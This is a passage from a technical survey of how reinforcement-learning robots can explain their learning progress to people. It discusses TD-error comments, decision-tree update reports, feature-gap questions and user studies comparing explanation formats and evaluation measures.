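Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens blame the task, which was so simple that teachers could follow the robot's progress without help. The emotions also gave teachers no reason to do anything differently, since they still had to teach green to a robot that expressed fear of it. They recommend testing such signals on harder tasks, with a robot that makes some decisions for itself and a teacher who can step in. Their explanation is reasonable, but it would apply equally to the task of moving two cubes between three pillars, where the observer could only stop the session.

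### The phrase table in the corridor

Applied to the corridor robot from the introduction, the phrase table gives these comments over its four episodes, with the TD errors in brackets.

| Episode | A to B | B to C | C to charger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "This is not good." (−0.001) | "That is not good at all." (−0.001) | "Excellent" (1) |
| 2 | "Mhmm" (−0.0009) | "Excellent" (0.9) | "Not bad." (0) |
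| 3 | "Excellent" (0.81) | "Not bad." (0) | "I am learning in baby steps." (0) |
| 4 | "Not bad." (0) | "I am learning in baby steps." (0) | "Not bad." (0) |

The robot moves right every time, which is always the best move, but in its first two comments it calls that move bad. From the fourth episode on, it has nothing left to learn, yet it keeps saying that it is learning in baby steps, and would do so for as long as it ran. The comments describe how far each result differed from what the robot expected. They cannot describe how well it acts, because its behaviour is identical in all four episodes.

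The robot's praise gets fainter as its estimate improves, and a slower learner makes this pattern clearer. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error on reaching the charger shrinks by a tenth each time. The robot would call its first 22 arrivals "Excellent", the next 88 "Very good", the next 87 "Good", and all arrivals from the 198th onwards "Not bad".

Wasted moves can even lead the robot to praise itself more. If the fast learner reaches C in its first episode, steps back to B and returns to C before going on to the charger, the detour lowers the value of C to −0.0019. The error on arrival is then 1.0019 instead of 1, just enough for the robot to say "WOW, exploring is good for me" instead of the "Excellent" it would have said after walking straight there.

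Bad luck produces the opposite mistake. If a fully trained robot's wheels slip in C and it rolls back to B, the TD error is −0.001 + 0.9 × 0.899 − 1, or about −0.19. Moving right was still the best choice, but the robot would say "It was not a good move at all" because the TD error does not distinguish a poor decision from a good one that turned out badly.

Some participants may still have used the comments successfully. Someone who hears "Not bad" and "baby steps" alternate for a whole episode can work out from the repetition that nothing is changing and press the button, even though the words suggest that there is more to learn. The face comes closer to the right message because it shows confidence when the error is zero, yet the people who saw the faces let the robot train for longer.

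The NAO robot expressed joy or distress only if the error was larger than 0.2 in either direction, so that it would stop showing emotions as it finished learning. In the corridor, that rule would remove the unfair criticism in the first episode and the baby steps at the end. But a robot that had learned nothing would be just as quiet on its way to its first reward. The phrase table has a similar problem in Murphy's version of the corridor, where a beginner's first errors are zero, like an expert's, so both robots would start with the same words. "That went as I expected" would be an accurate phrase for a zero error, but it is true of both robots, so a listener couldn't tell from it which one can find the charger.

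## Telling users what has been learned and what is missing

A robot can avoid the ambiguity of phrases such as "Not bad" or "I am getting better" by reporting what it now does differently or what it still does not know. After its first episode, the corridor robot could say, "I have learned that moving right from C reaches the charger. I have not yet learned that moving right from A or B leads there." After its fourth, it could say, "Moving right is best in every cell, and the last episode changed nothing." A teacher could then tell a beginner from an expert and know which cells need more practice.

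### Reporting a change in a decision tree

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Human-Robot Teams*, Pynadath, Gurney and Wang (2022) studied a simulated robot that represents its current policy as a decision tree. The robot explains a decision by describing the path through the tree, the same kind of path Zhang and colleagues gave to a language model. It explains what it has learned by describing how the latest update changed the tree.

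The robot and a human partner search 45 buildings for threats. The robot enters each building first with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, then recommends whether the person should put on protective gear. The gear always works but takes a little time to put on. Anyone who meets a threat without it dies in the simulation and loses much more time. The sensors can be wrong, and the robot learns from the results how much to rely on them.

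Suppose, as an invented example, that the robot's tree has a single test:

- Chemicals detected: recommend gear.
- No chemicals detected: recommend no gear.

In a bank, the robot detects no chemicals but hears hostile voices. It recommends no gear, and there is a gunman inside. After the update, the tree has a second test:

- Chemicals detected: recommend gear.
- No chemicals, but hostile voices: recommend gear.
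- No chemicals and no hostile voices: recommend no gear.

The advice has changed in only one situation, so the explanation reads: "I was wrong about the bank. From now on I will recommend gear when I hear hostile voices, even if I detect no chemicals."

An update can also leave the tree unchanged. Suppose the reward is −1 for gear and −20 for death, and each building is a separate episode. For a building with voices but no chemicals, the robot's Q-values are −1 for gear and −0.5 for no gear. The death produces a TD error of −20 − (−0.5) = −19.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of "no gear" falls to −2.45, below that of "gear", and the advice changes. With a learning rate of 0.02, it falls only to −0.89, which is still above −1, so the robot would make the same mistake again.

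The TD error is the same in both cases, so a robot that chose its comments by TD error would say the same thing in each. Comparing the trees distinguishes them, and the slower learner would say, "I was wrong about the bank, but I would still give the same advice." In a similar sample message from the experiment, the robot admitted a mistake about an unemployment office, said "I've updated the parameters of my model", and added that the same readings would lead to the same recommendation.

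A program that makes this comparison should look at the advice the trees give rather than their shape. A tree that tests for voices first and chemicals second can give the same advice as the updated tree above, so reporting the different order would describe a change that the user will never see. The comparison may also miss a real change in the policy, because a surrogate tree simplifies the policy, as Habibian and colleagues note.

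### What the reports did to people's decisions

The experiment compared three groups. The first heard only the robot's assessment, for example, that a building was safe. The second also heard the reasons for the assessment, and the third heard the assessment, the reasons and what the robot had learned. The researchers scripted the sensor readings, so everyone received the same advice in the same order, including five mistakes.

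*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) reports that the group told about the agent's learning followed its advice significantly more often than the other two groups and made significantly more correct decisions. The extra compliance seemed to come from advice not to wear gear. Following that advice takes more trust, because wearing unnecessary gear wastes only a little time, while missing a threat is fatal.

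The rise in correct decisions does not by itself show that the reports helped people judge the robot, because people could also have improved by obeying it more often. The robot was right about 40 of the 45 buildings, so a person who always obeyed would have made 40 correct decisions, while participants averaged about 29. If people follow good and bad advice equally often, a rise of ten percentage points in compliance adds about 3.5 correct decisions, even if nobody understands the robot better. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare how often each group followed the correct advice and the mistaken advice. Two of the mistakes were deadly, and people who had become more willing to enter without gear may have been more willing to do so in those buildings too.

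The experiment also had no group that heard a vague report, such as "I was wrong, and I have learned from it." The admission of error may therefore have mattered more than the content of the report.

People's behaviour is more revealing than their opinions of the robot. Gurney and colleagues found that participants who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, by about 0.1 on a seven-point scale for each extra correct choice, although it had given everyone the same advice. In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), people who followed the robot's advice straight after its first mistake complied about 19 percentage points more often for the rest of the mission. Higher scores on a questionnaire about general willingness to trust others predicted less compliance, not more.

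Explanations may also work better when people can influence how a robot behaves while it learns. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (2023) reports that 26 study participants found a robot's behaviour more legible when its learning took their preferences into account than when it only explained itself. Combining preferences with explanations made the robot even more transparent.

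### Naming what the teacher left out

While a tree comparison describes what a robot has learned, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for finding and naming what a robot has not learned. The robot receives no rewards and instead infers from demonstrations the reward that a person has in mind, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

In their example, someone guides a robot arm to show it how to carry coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't mind how close the cup gets to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

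The robot scores a movement by adding up its features, such as distance from the laptop, each multiplied by a weight. It assumes that people choose a movement with

probability proportional to exp(sum of attention × weight × feature)

If the person paid no attention to the laptop, that term is zero whatever its weight. Every weight then fits the demonstrations equally well, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help.

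The robot finds such gaps by measuring how much each feature varies between demonstrations. People who control a feature tend to keep it steady, so a large spread suggests that the demonstrator neglected it. The threshold for a large spread depends on the feature, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each one and record the typical spread. The robot then works out which combination of neglected features best explains the demonstrations it saw.

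Suppose the observed spread in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.4 if the person neglected the laptop and 0.1 if not. For the cup's tilt, the likelihoods are 0.05 and 0.5. If all four combinations were equally probable beforehand, the calculation is:

| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 18% |
| Laptop distance | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 73% |
| Cup tilt | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 2% |
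| Both | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 7% |

The robot would ask about the laptop. Irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple, also vary a lot, so a language model removes features that a typical person would not care about.

Using a template, the robot then says "I am uncertain how to handle" the distance to the laptop and asks for a demonstration that focuses on it. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it gives them high weight for the named feature and low weight for the others. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

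The robot can perform well despite a gap in its knowledge. In simulation, it often stayed close to the table without having learned that it should, because movements that were good in the other three respects tended to keep it close to the table too. Users can therefore learn from a report of what is missing about a problem that they can't yet see in the robot's behaviour.

### The study with a real arm

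Twelve people each taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot either asked for a demonstration without further guidance, first performed the movement it currently rated best, or named the feature it was uncertain about. In the third condition, it always named the right feature. The researchers told participants all four goals beforehand: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from electronics and people.

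The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's choice of movements, as a share of the range between the worst and best available. Naming the feature led to a gain of 0.021, while the unguided request led to a loss of 0.018 and showing the movement led to a loss of 0.016. The advantage of naming the feature was statistically significant but small, at about four percentage points.

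Most of the benefit came from the weighting. When the researchers weighted all features equally, demonstrations given after a feature was named led to a loss of 0.017, about the same as the others. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. A robot that found the gap, didn't mention it, and interpreted the next demonstrations as if they concerned the laptop might have done nearly as well. Merker and colleagues reply that only the spoken request justifies this interpretation, since otherwise the person could be concentrating on anything. Their argument is consistent with another result, which is that people who had watched the robot's movement often misidentified what it was missing.

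The robot's wording also caused problems. When it said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some participants kept the mug as far away as possible, while others showed it a safe working distance and came closer than they had before, so the average distance hardly changed. A request that included the robot's current guess, such as "I think it is fine to pass close to the laptop. Is that right?", might have prevented these opposite responses. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

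Participants didn't find the explanations less work. Five preferred them, and five others preferred to see the robot's movement, including one who liked having a concrete path to correct. A robot could easily offer both.

### Offering a choice between two movements

A person who neglected a feature because the task was difficult may struggle with it again. The robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up to this work, therefore shows the person two movements and asks which is better.

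The robot first corrects its beliefs about the weights. It keeps what it learned about well-taught features, treats every weight for a neglected feature as equally plausible, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, which the researchers call an informed prior. It then picks the pair of movements for which the user's answer should reduce its uncertainty most. If it is unsure only about the weight for distance to a person, the two movements will differ mainly in that distance. The robot can also name the feature and ask the user to focus on it.

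In simulation, the informed prior improved the robot's choices by an average of 13% over the standard method after five questions. The researchers then had twelve people try all four combinations of the robot with and without the prior and the spoken explanation. Each person answered ten questions for each of two tasks about movements shown on a screen.

| | Informed prior | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
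| Quality of the learned reward | better (p < 0.001) | better (p < 0.001) |
| Perceived workload | no effect (p = 0.985) | lower (p = 0.002) |

The combination worked better than the two separate effects would predict (p = 0.002). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. They did not significantly improve participants' sense of being able to express what the robot needed to learn, and participants showed no significant preference for them. One participant was unsure how much weight to give the named feature compared with the other features.

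This is stronger evidence for explanations than the earlier study provides, because explanations had an effect with either prior. But the robot again interpreted answers differently when it had given an explanation, so the benefit doesn't come only from people giving better answers. People also rated choosing as less physically demanding than guiding the arm (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), although different groups gave the two ratings.

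### How a decision settles during training

Besides changed rules and neglected features, robots could report how stable their decisions are under small changes to the situation. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures this stability in agents and tracks how it develops during training.

The program describes each state by a few variables. In Taxi, a standard test, these are the taxi's two coordinates, the passenger's location and the destination. Starting from one state, the program changes one variable at a time and checks whether the agent would still take the same action. It repeats this from every state where the action stays the same, and these connected states form the robustness region. The program also finds the smallest changes that would lead to a different action.

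They examined two situations at different stages of training:

| Training | Passenger at the taxi's location | Passenger further south |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drives into a wall, 9 states in region | – |
| Halfway | Picks up passenger, 3 states | Drives north, 1 state |
| Complete | Picks up passenger, 3 states | Drives south, 125 states |

The three states in the trained agent's pickup region differ only in the passenger's destination. A template could express this as "I will pick up this passenger wherever they want to go, but not if I am one square away." Halfway through training, the agent could report, "I know when to pick up a passenger here, but I don't yet know how to reach one further south." A teacher would find this much more useful than an overall success rate.

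The size of the region isn't enough to tell users what the agent has learned. A small region shows precision when the agent picks up a passenger but confusion when it is driving. A large region can also be misleading, since an agent that always drove north would have a region covering every state. To say that the agent "knows" something, the program also needs a way to tell which action is right. The regions can include situations that the agent would never meet, and the user must be able to understand the variables. *STACHE* presents its results as coloured maps, so no one has tested whether people would understand them as speech.

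### Claiming too much or too little

In the reconnaissance study, the robot was equally accurate in all three groups, but people followed its advice more when it described its learning. The extra compliance helped because the advice was usually right. If the robot were right only 40% of the time, the same ten-point rise in compliance would lead to about one fewer correct decision in 45 buildings. A robot that overstates what it has learned is therefore most dangerous early in training, when it is often wrong and has the most changes to report.

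A robot can also overstate its knowledge by not asking questions. The coffee-carrying robot treats a steady feature as well taught, but a feature can be steady by chance. If every practice route passed the laptop at the same distance, the robot might never ask about it. The same could happen if the language model discarded something that this user cares about. A user who has heard the robot ask about other gaps may reasonably assume that there are no others.

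Understating what a robot has learned also causes problems. If the robot in the follow-up work wrongly decides that someone neglected a feature, it discards what it had learned about that feature. In simulation, its choices were worse until new answers replaced the lost information. People may also neglect whatever the robot does not mention. When it asked for demonstrations of keeping away from a person, the spread in distance from the laptop was more than three times as large as with an unguided request. Naming the wrong feature could therefore draw attention away from the one that needs it. Neither user study measured this, because the robot's diagnosis was always correct.

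A report that is correct at first can come to understate what the robot is missing if the robot keeps repeating it. In simulations with one neglected feature, questions with explanations helped at first, but the robot's choices later got worse. The answers concerned only the named feature, so its weight kept growing. The method caps the sum of the squared weights at 1, so if the laptop's weight reaches 0.9, the weight for keeping the cup upright can be at most about 0.44. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people to consider more features as the robot resolves its uncertainty, but they have not yet tested when the robot should do so.

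## Testing whether users understand a policy

Someone who hears the delivery robot explain when it charges may find the explanation clear and trust the robot more as a result, yet still not know what the robot will do when its battery is full and it is holding a parcel. Researchers can measure what an explanation achieves in several ways, but each can miss something.

| Measure | Example for the delivery robot | What it can miss |
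|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | How clear was the explanation? | Whether the person learned anything from it |
| Trust rating | Would you rely on this robot? | Whether the robot deserves the trust |
| Action prediction | The battery is low and the door is open. What will the robot do next? | Whether the person knows the reason or guessed |
| Goal identification | What is the robot trying to achieve? | Whether the person knows how it acts in particular states |
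| Matching | Which of these three robots does the description fit? | Everything except the one difference that gave the answer away |
| Scored account | Describe how the robot decides when to charge. | Anything the person knows but does not write down |

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation but not whether they can use it. They would keep the ratings but add tests of what people can do. Asking people to predict the agent's next action is the easiest test to score, because the researcher only has to run the policy to get the right answer. But people can often guess correctly when there are few possible actions, and a single step reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds of steps to reach its goal. The explanation also can't mention the next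 action without giving away the answer, which rules out sentences such as "I'm about to charge".

They also suggest asking users what would have to change in a state for the agent to act differently. This has a similar drawback, because a good answer to "Why didn't you charge?" often contains the solution.

People can also do well on a prediction test by remembering examples they have seen. To avoid this, *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) showed people a summary of a policy and then asked them to predict the agent's actions in states the summary had left out, so they had to generalise from the examples to answer correctly.

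Tests that ask people to match a description to an agent are easier to pass. In a study by Admoni and colleagues, participants preferred written summaries to videos but identified agents no better from the summaries. One agent headed for its goal, one could see only nearby squares, and one moved at random. A reader who had learned only that an agent wandered aimlessly could have picked out the random one.

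### Describing an agent and predicting it

Even the objective measures can disagree, as they did in an early study of non-experts. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people at a university, none of whom majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. The explanations were visual, so the study provides a baseline for understanding but no evidence about explanations in words.

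The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent had to attack one of four areas of a map at each of 14 decision points. One group saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's estimates. Another saw bars that split each Q-value into types of reward, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each point, participants predicted the agent's attack before seeing its choice and any explanation.

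At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers gave 25% for each of four basic ideas, with small bonuses for subtler points and small deductions for errors. Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The bars also helped people notice a flaw in the agent's estimates, though only eight people pointed it out, all of whom had seen the bars. The agent expected to lose points for damaging friends even when attacking an enemy, because it had formed its estimates while exploring, when random moves sometimes hit friends.

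No group was consistently best at predicting the attacks. At three decision points, the people who had both explanations were the least accurate and those who had neither were the most accurate. One person with no explanation correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, everyone who had only the bars was wrong. The agent's own health was important there, and people needed the maps to see how much it influenced the agent.

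The group that described the agent best was therefore sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. People can describe an agent by reporting the general principles they have understood, but to predict an action they must work out which principle matters in a given state, and in this study they had to do so under time pressure. At four decision points, at least 75% of the people who got no explanations still predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues suggest that explanations on demand would help those who need them without overwhelming the rest.

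### Satisfied readers who have learned little

A direct way to separate liking an explanation from understanding the policy is to give some users a placebic explanation, which looks like a reason but only restates what they already know.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tried this with 189 people who had to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim their state pension. The task did not involve reinforcement learning, but the design would suit a study of policies. All participants practised on ten cases and saw the correct age after each. One group also received placebic explanations, another informative ones, and the third none. All three groups then did ten more cases without help and earned money for accuracy.

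People who had read informative explanations made smaller errors than those who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025), and earned more than both that group and the group given no explanation. Placebic explanations did not improve performance compared with no explanation. Yet people were equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, so a satisfaction survey alone would not have shown that the informative ones were better. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) reports the same pattern for people solving puzzles, although in that study placebic explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none.

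Ratings can also miss differences between explanations in studies of learning agents. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), people gave an agent feedback on a board and then saw examples of how its behaviour had changed. Average satisfaction was similar whether the examples used the same board (4.98), boards chosen for a salient contrast (4.90) or random boards (4.61). People who saw the same board agreed most strongly that the explanations had shown the effect of their feedback. But those who saw the salient contrasts were the most willing to let the agent act for them and ended up with the best agents.

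Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence from reinforcement learning in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four agents to play the arcade game *Ms. Pacman*, each with a different reward. One agent earned reward for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, and one for staying alive. The fourth lost reward for every moment it survived, so it learned to die quickly. One hundred participants tried four kinds of explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal.

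| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of the rewards the agent expects over 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Users rated the sentence about the next action almost as high for understanding as the video, but those who read it did little better than guessing. Those who felt "very confident" about an answer based on it were right only 20.8% of the time. The text and chart of expected rewards ranked second for accuracy but last in the ratings.

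Although expected rewards came second, people who saw them were close to guessing for three of the four agents. They identified the fourth, whose goal was to die, 50.5% of the time. Only that agent's rewards were negative, so people could have recognized it by the minus sign without understanding anything else about it. The study also doesn't show whether words work worse than video, because the sentence described a single action and the video showed what might follow.

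People probably thought the sentence had helped because they had guessed a goal that made sense to them. The rating question was specifically about the agent's goal, so they were not just reporting that the sentence was easy to read. Each goal was the right answer 100 times, but people who read the sentence chose "survive" 144 times and "lose a life" only 86 times. Such a guess feels like understanding until something contradicts it. Readers of language-model explanations may overlook hallucinations for the same reason. Including a goal that no sensible player would have, as Towers and colleagues did, was therefore a good way to find out whether people had learned about the agent or were relying on common sense.

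Shymanski and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated their own understanding lower after taking a test on it. Ratings collected only before a test will therefore tend to overstate what people know. Researchers can measure the size of this overstatement by collecting ratings both before and after the test.

### Words, trees and pictures

Explanations that differ in format usually differ in content too. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) avoided this in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* by giving people the same policy in four equally faithful and complete formats. The policy was a small decision tree that controlled a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each of the 231 participants saw it as a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program made of "if"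 and "else" statements.

Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four short clips, predicted the car's next moves from five options and rated their confidence. Finally, they answered the same four questions again with the explanation in front of them. The main score was

score = sum of (confidence × result) with the explanation − the same sum without it

Here the result is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence runs from 0.2 to 1. Someone who first got two predictions right and two wrong, all at 0.6 confidence, would have a first sum of 0. If they then got all four right at 0.8, their second sum and their score would both be 3.2. A person who became more confident in a wrong answer would lose points.

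The researchers estimated that people with the tree got 1.1 more of the four predictions right than people with the paragraph, and 1.3 more than people with the simplified text. The tree also raised the main score by 2.5 points, and the program by 1.4, compared with the simplified text. Yet people rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program. Trust did not differ significantly between the formats.

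A tree may work better than a paragraph in a prediction task because the reader can start at the top, answer each question about the traffic and arrive at an action. A paragraph contains the same tests, but the reader has to find the sentence that applies. The experiment can rank the formats but can't show how much any of them helped, because no group answered the questions twice without an explanation. Some people may have improved just because they were seeing the clips for the second time.

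Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, used the same 231 participants to examine differences between users. Only 46 reported any experience of computer science. The more experience participants had, the more the tree and the program improved their predictions relative to the simplified text. The texts' lead over the program in rated usefulness also shrank with experience. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference. Half of the participants had seen the car crash at the end of the first video, which worsened their attitude to the agent but did not affect their scores.

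According to the 2022 version, people with little experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree. The 2024 version makes the weaker claim that their scores improved in relative terms. The weaker claim is safer because the analysis shows that the gap between the formats depends on experience but does not establish which format is better for beginners.

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers should adapt explanations to each user. The simplest method, letting people choose the format they like best, would have left many participants in this experiment worse at predicting what the car would do. The researchers cite later work in which explanations chosen to balance preference and performance led to less misplaced compliance than explanations chosen by preference alone.

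Another comparison seems to contradict the popularity of text. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers "why?", "why not?" and "when?" questions with diagrams of the conditions that lead to each action. Ten graduate students in computer science compared it with sentences produced by Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the diagrams and rated them significantly higher for trust and for how easy they were to understand and to process mentally. Several gave up on the text, and one said it "made no sense".

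The difference in content may explain much of this. The text listed every condition under which the agent took an action, while the diagram for a "when?" question showed only the three rules that covered the most states. A sentence limited to those three rules might have been much more popular. The participants were also computer scientists, a group that valued text less in the highway experiment.

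The study also did not test whether the diagrams improved understanding. Participants told the experimenter when they thought they had understood an answer. For a "why?" question, this took an average of 40 seconds with the diagrams and 98 seconds with the text. These times would be a useful measure of effort if everyone had then answered a question about the policy. Without that check, there is no way to tell whether a quick reader understood the answer or was satisfied too soon.

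### Seven kinds of explanation for the same advice

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared more explanation formats with 286 people, although the explanations did not describe a policy. A virtual agent advised participants as they answered common-sense questions about imaginary people. The researchers wrote the explanations to keep their quality high, and made the agent give wrong advice on 5 of the 14 main questions. Each person saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none, then completed a 30-item survey about how explainable the agent was, scored from 30 to 210.

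| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| What would have to change for the second-likeliest answer to be right | 177 |
| Similar past cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Relevance score for each feature | 167 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

The probabilities scored significantly lower than every other kind of explanation. Cruz and colleagues' non-experts liked probabilities, but the alternative in that trial was a Q-value alone. In Silva and colleagues' study, only the explanation in the top row scored significantly higher than no explanation.

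These ratings were only weakly related to performance. The groups did not differ significantly in how many questions they answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the agent or how often they followed its advice. Across all participants, the explainability rating correlated at 0.56 with trust but only 0.15 with accuracy, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Including wrong advice is useful because it tests whether explanations help people reject mistakes. None of the explanations measurably helped, perhaps because those for wrong answers were written to support those answers.

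### When to explain, and at what length

A robot that explains itself while it works must also decide when to speak and how much to say. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi showed people four videos of robots moving or folding cloths. Some saw a short caption for each action, such as "Folding the cloth", and others saw a longer one, such as "Taking one end of the cloth to fold". The captions appeared either throughout the task or only as alerts when something unexpected happened. A fifth group saw no captions.

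The researchers cut each video into clips. Participants put the clips in order and answered questions about the robot's intention. The two tasks together gave a transparency score from 0 to 8. The researchers recruited 85 people and kept 58 after checking the quality of their answers.

| Captions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short, throughout | 7.19 |
| Long, only as alerts | 6.73 |
| None | 6.63 |
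| Short, only as alerts | 5.95 |
| Long, throughout | 5.75 |

People who saw short captions in real time scored highest, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and some groups had ten people or fewer. The test also left little room for improvement, since people without captions already scored 6.63 out of 8. They could work out for themselves that a robot picks up a cloth before it puts it down.

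Nair and colleagues suggest that detailed alerts could help when a robot's behaviour is hard to follow. In one video, a cloth came unfolded and the robot handed it to a person. People who saw long alerts scored highest, at 7.08, but those who saw no captions scored 7.00. The difference is small, so the study is a better reason to run a larger experiment than a guide to how robots should speak. The captions also described the robot's actions but not its reasons, so the results may not apply to explanations of a policy.

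### Teaching a policy through mistakes

People may understand a policy better if they have to work with it instead of only reading or watching an explanation. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrows a method from mathematics teaching in which pupils explain and correct a wrong solution.

In the experiment, 39 people learned the policies of two simulated robots. One was a taxi that delivered packages and lost reward for driving through mud. The other could reach its destination more cheaply by picking up a skateboard. Coloured shapes replaced the mud and other features so that people could not rely on what they already knew. Everyone watched the same demonstrations of the best routes and then practised on new maps, with feedback after each mistake:

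- The control group predicted the robot's route.
- The self-explanation group predicted the route and explained their reasoning in writing.
- The erroneous-example group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the right one.

The wrong routes came from errors that many people had made in an earlier study. For example, some had sent the taxi through mud because they underestimated how much reward it lost there.

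The tests recorded whether each predicted route was the best one and also measured its regret, the reward lost by taking it instead of the best route. Suppose driving through mud reduces the reward by 3, while driving round it takes two extra moves that each reduce the reward by 1. Someone who sends the taxi through the mud has a regret of 1, while someone who sends it on a ten-move route around the map has a much larger one. Both are wrong, but the first person is much closer to understanding the policy.

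Participants took one test right after training, and 30 took another 24 to 36 hours later. None of the study's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, in how they rated their understanding, or in how taxing they found the learning. Between the two tests, the self-explanation and erroneous-example groups improved slightly while the control group got worse. Narayan takes this as a sign that the new methods help people remember a policy, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.59 for the number of best routes and 0.23 for regret). Five of the 13 people in the self-explanation group also missed the second test, so a few individuals could have produced the trend.

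The written explanations were more informative. Of the 25 people who had to write them, 15 mostly reasoned about the reward or penalty for each map feature. They generally did better than those who copied earlier demonstrations or restated the task. This may mean that thinking about rewards and penalties helps people predict what a robot will do, or that people who are good at such puzzles tend to think that way. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by telling half of the learners to look for the rewards and penalties.

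The delayed test is worth copying even though the teaching method had no clear effect. An operator may not need to use what they learned about a robot's policy until it misbehaves a day later, so an explanation that people can apply only while it is on the screen would be of little use.

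## Measuring how well users judge learning progress

To test whether someone understands a finished policy, a researcher can run the policy and compare its actions with the person's predictions. While an agent is still learning, the right answers keep changing. The statement "It can't find the charger yet" may be true when an observer starts watching and false ten episodes later. The researcher therefore needs to decide what counts as progress, then record how much the agent has made at each point.

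### Choosing a reference

The obvious measures to compare users' judgments with are the reward per episode, the success rate, and the convergence of the policy or the values. These can indicate different amounts of progress, even in the corridor from the introduction. Suppose the robot has a learning rate of 0.1 and, by luck, goes right on every step of its first three episodes. From then on, "right" has the highest Q-value in every cell, so the robot keeps going right without luck.

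| Sign that learning is complete | First episode at which it appears |
|---|---|
| The robot earns the highest possible reward | 1 |
| "Right" has the highest Q-value in every cell | 3 |
| The robot has succeeded five times in a row | 5 |
| All three values for "right" are within 0.01 of their final level | 79 |

An observer who stops the robot after ten episodes has stopped late according to the first three signs, but far too early according to the last. The first sign is misleading because after one episode the robot would go left from A if it followed its Q-values. The second is fragile because after three episodes the Q-value for "right" in A is only 0.0005 higher than the one for "left", and six wheel slips in a row would reverse the order.

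An agent that uses a neural network may never settle on a fixed policy. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the highest-valued action changed in agents learning to play Atari games. In a typical set-up, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. The researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the highest-valued action in about 5% of states. A study therefore can't wait for such a policy to stop changing before it counts the agent as having stopped improving.

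Habibian and colleagues describe two further reference measures for robots that learn what a person wants. Parameter error is the squared difference between the weights the robot has learned and the correct ones. Regret is the reward lost by acting on the learned weights. Suppose a robot should give safety a weight of 0.6 and speed 0.4, but has learned 0.9 and 0.1. Its parameter error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, but its regret is zero if it still picks the best route.

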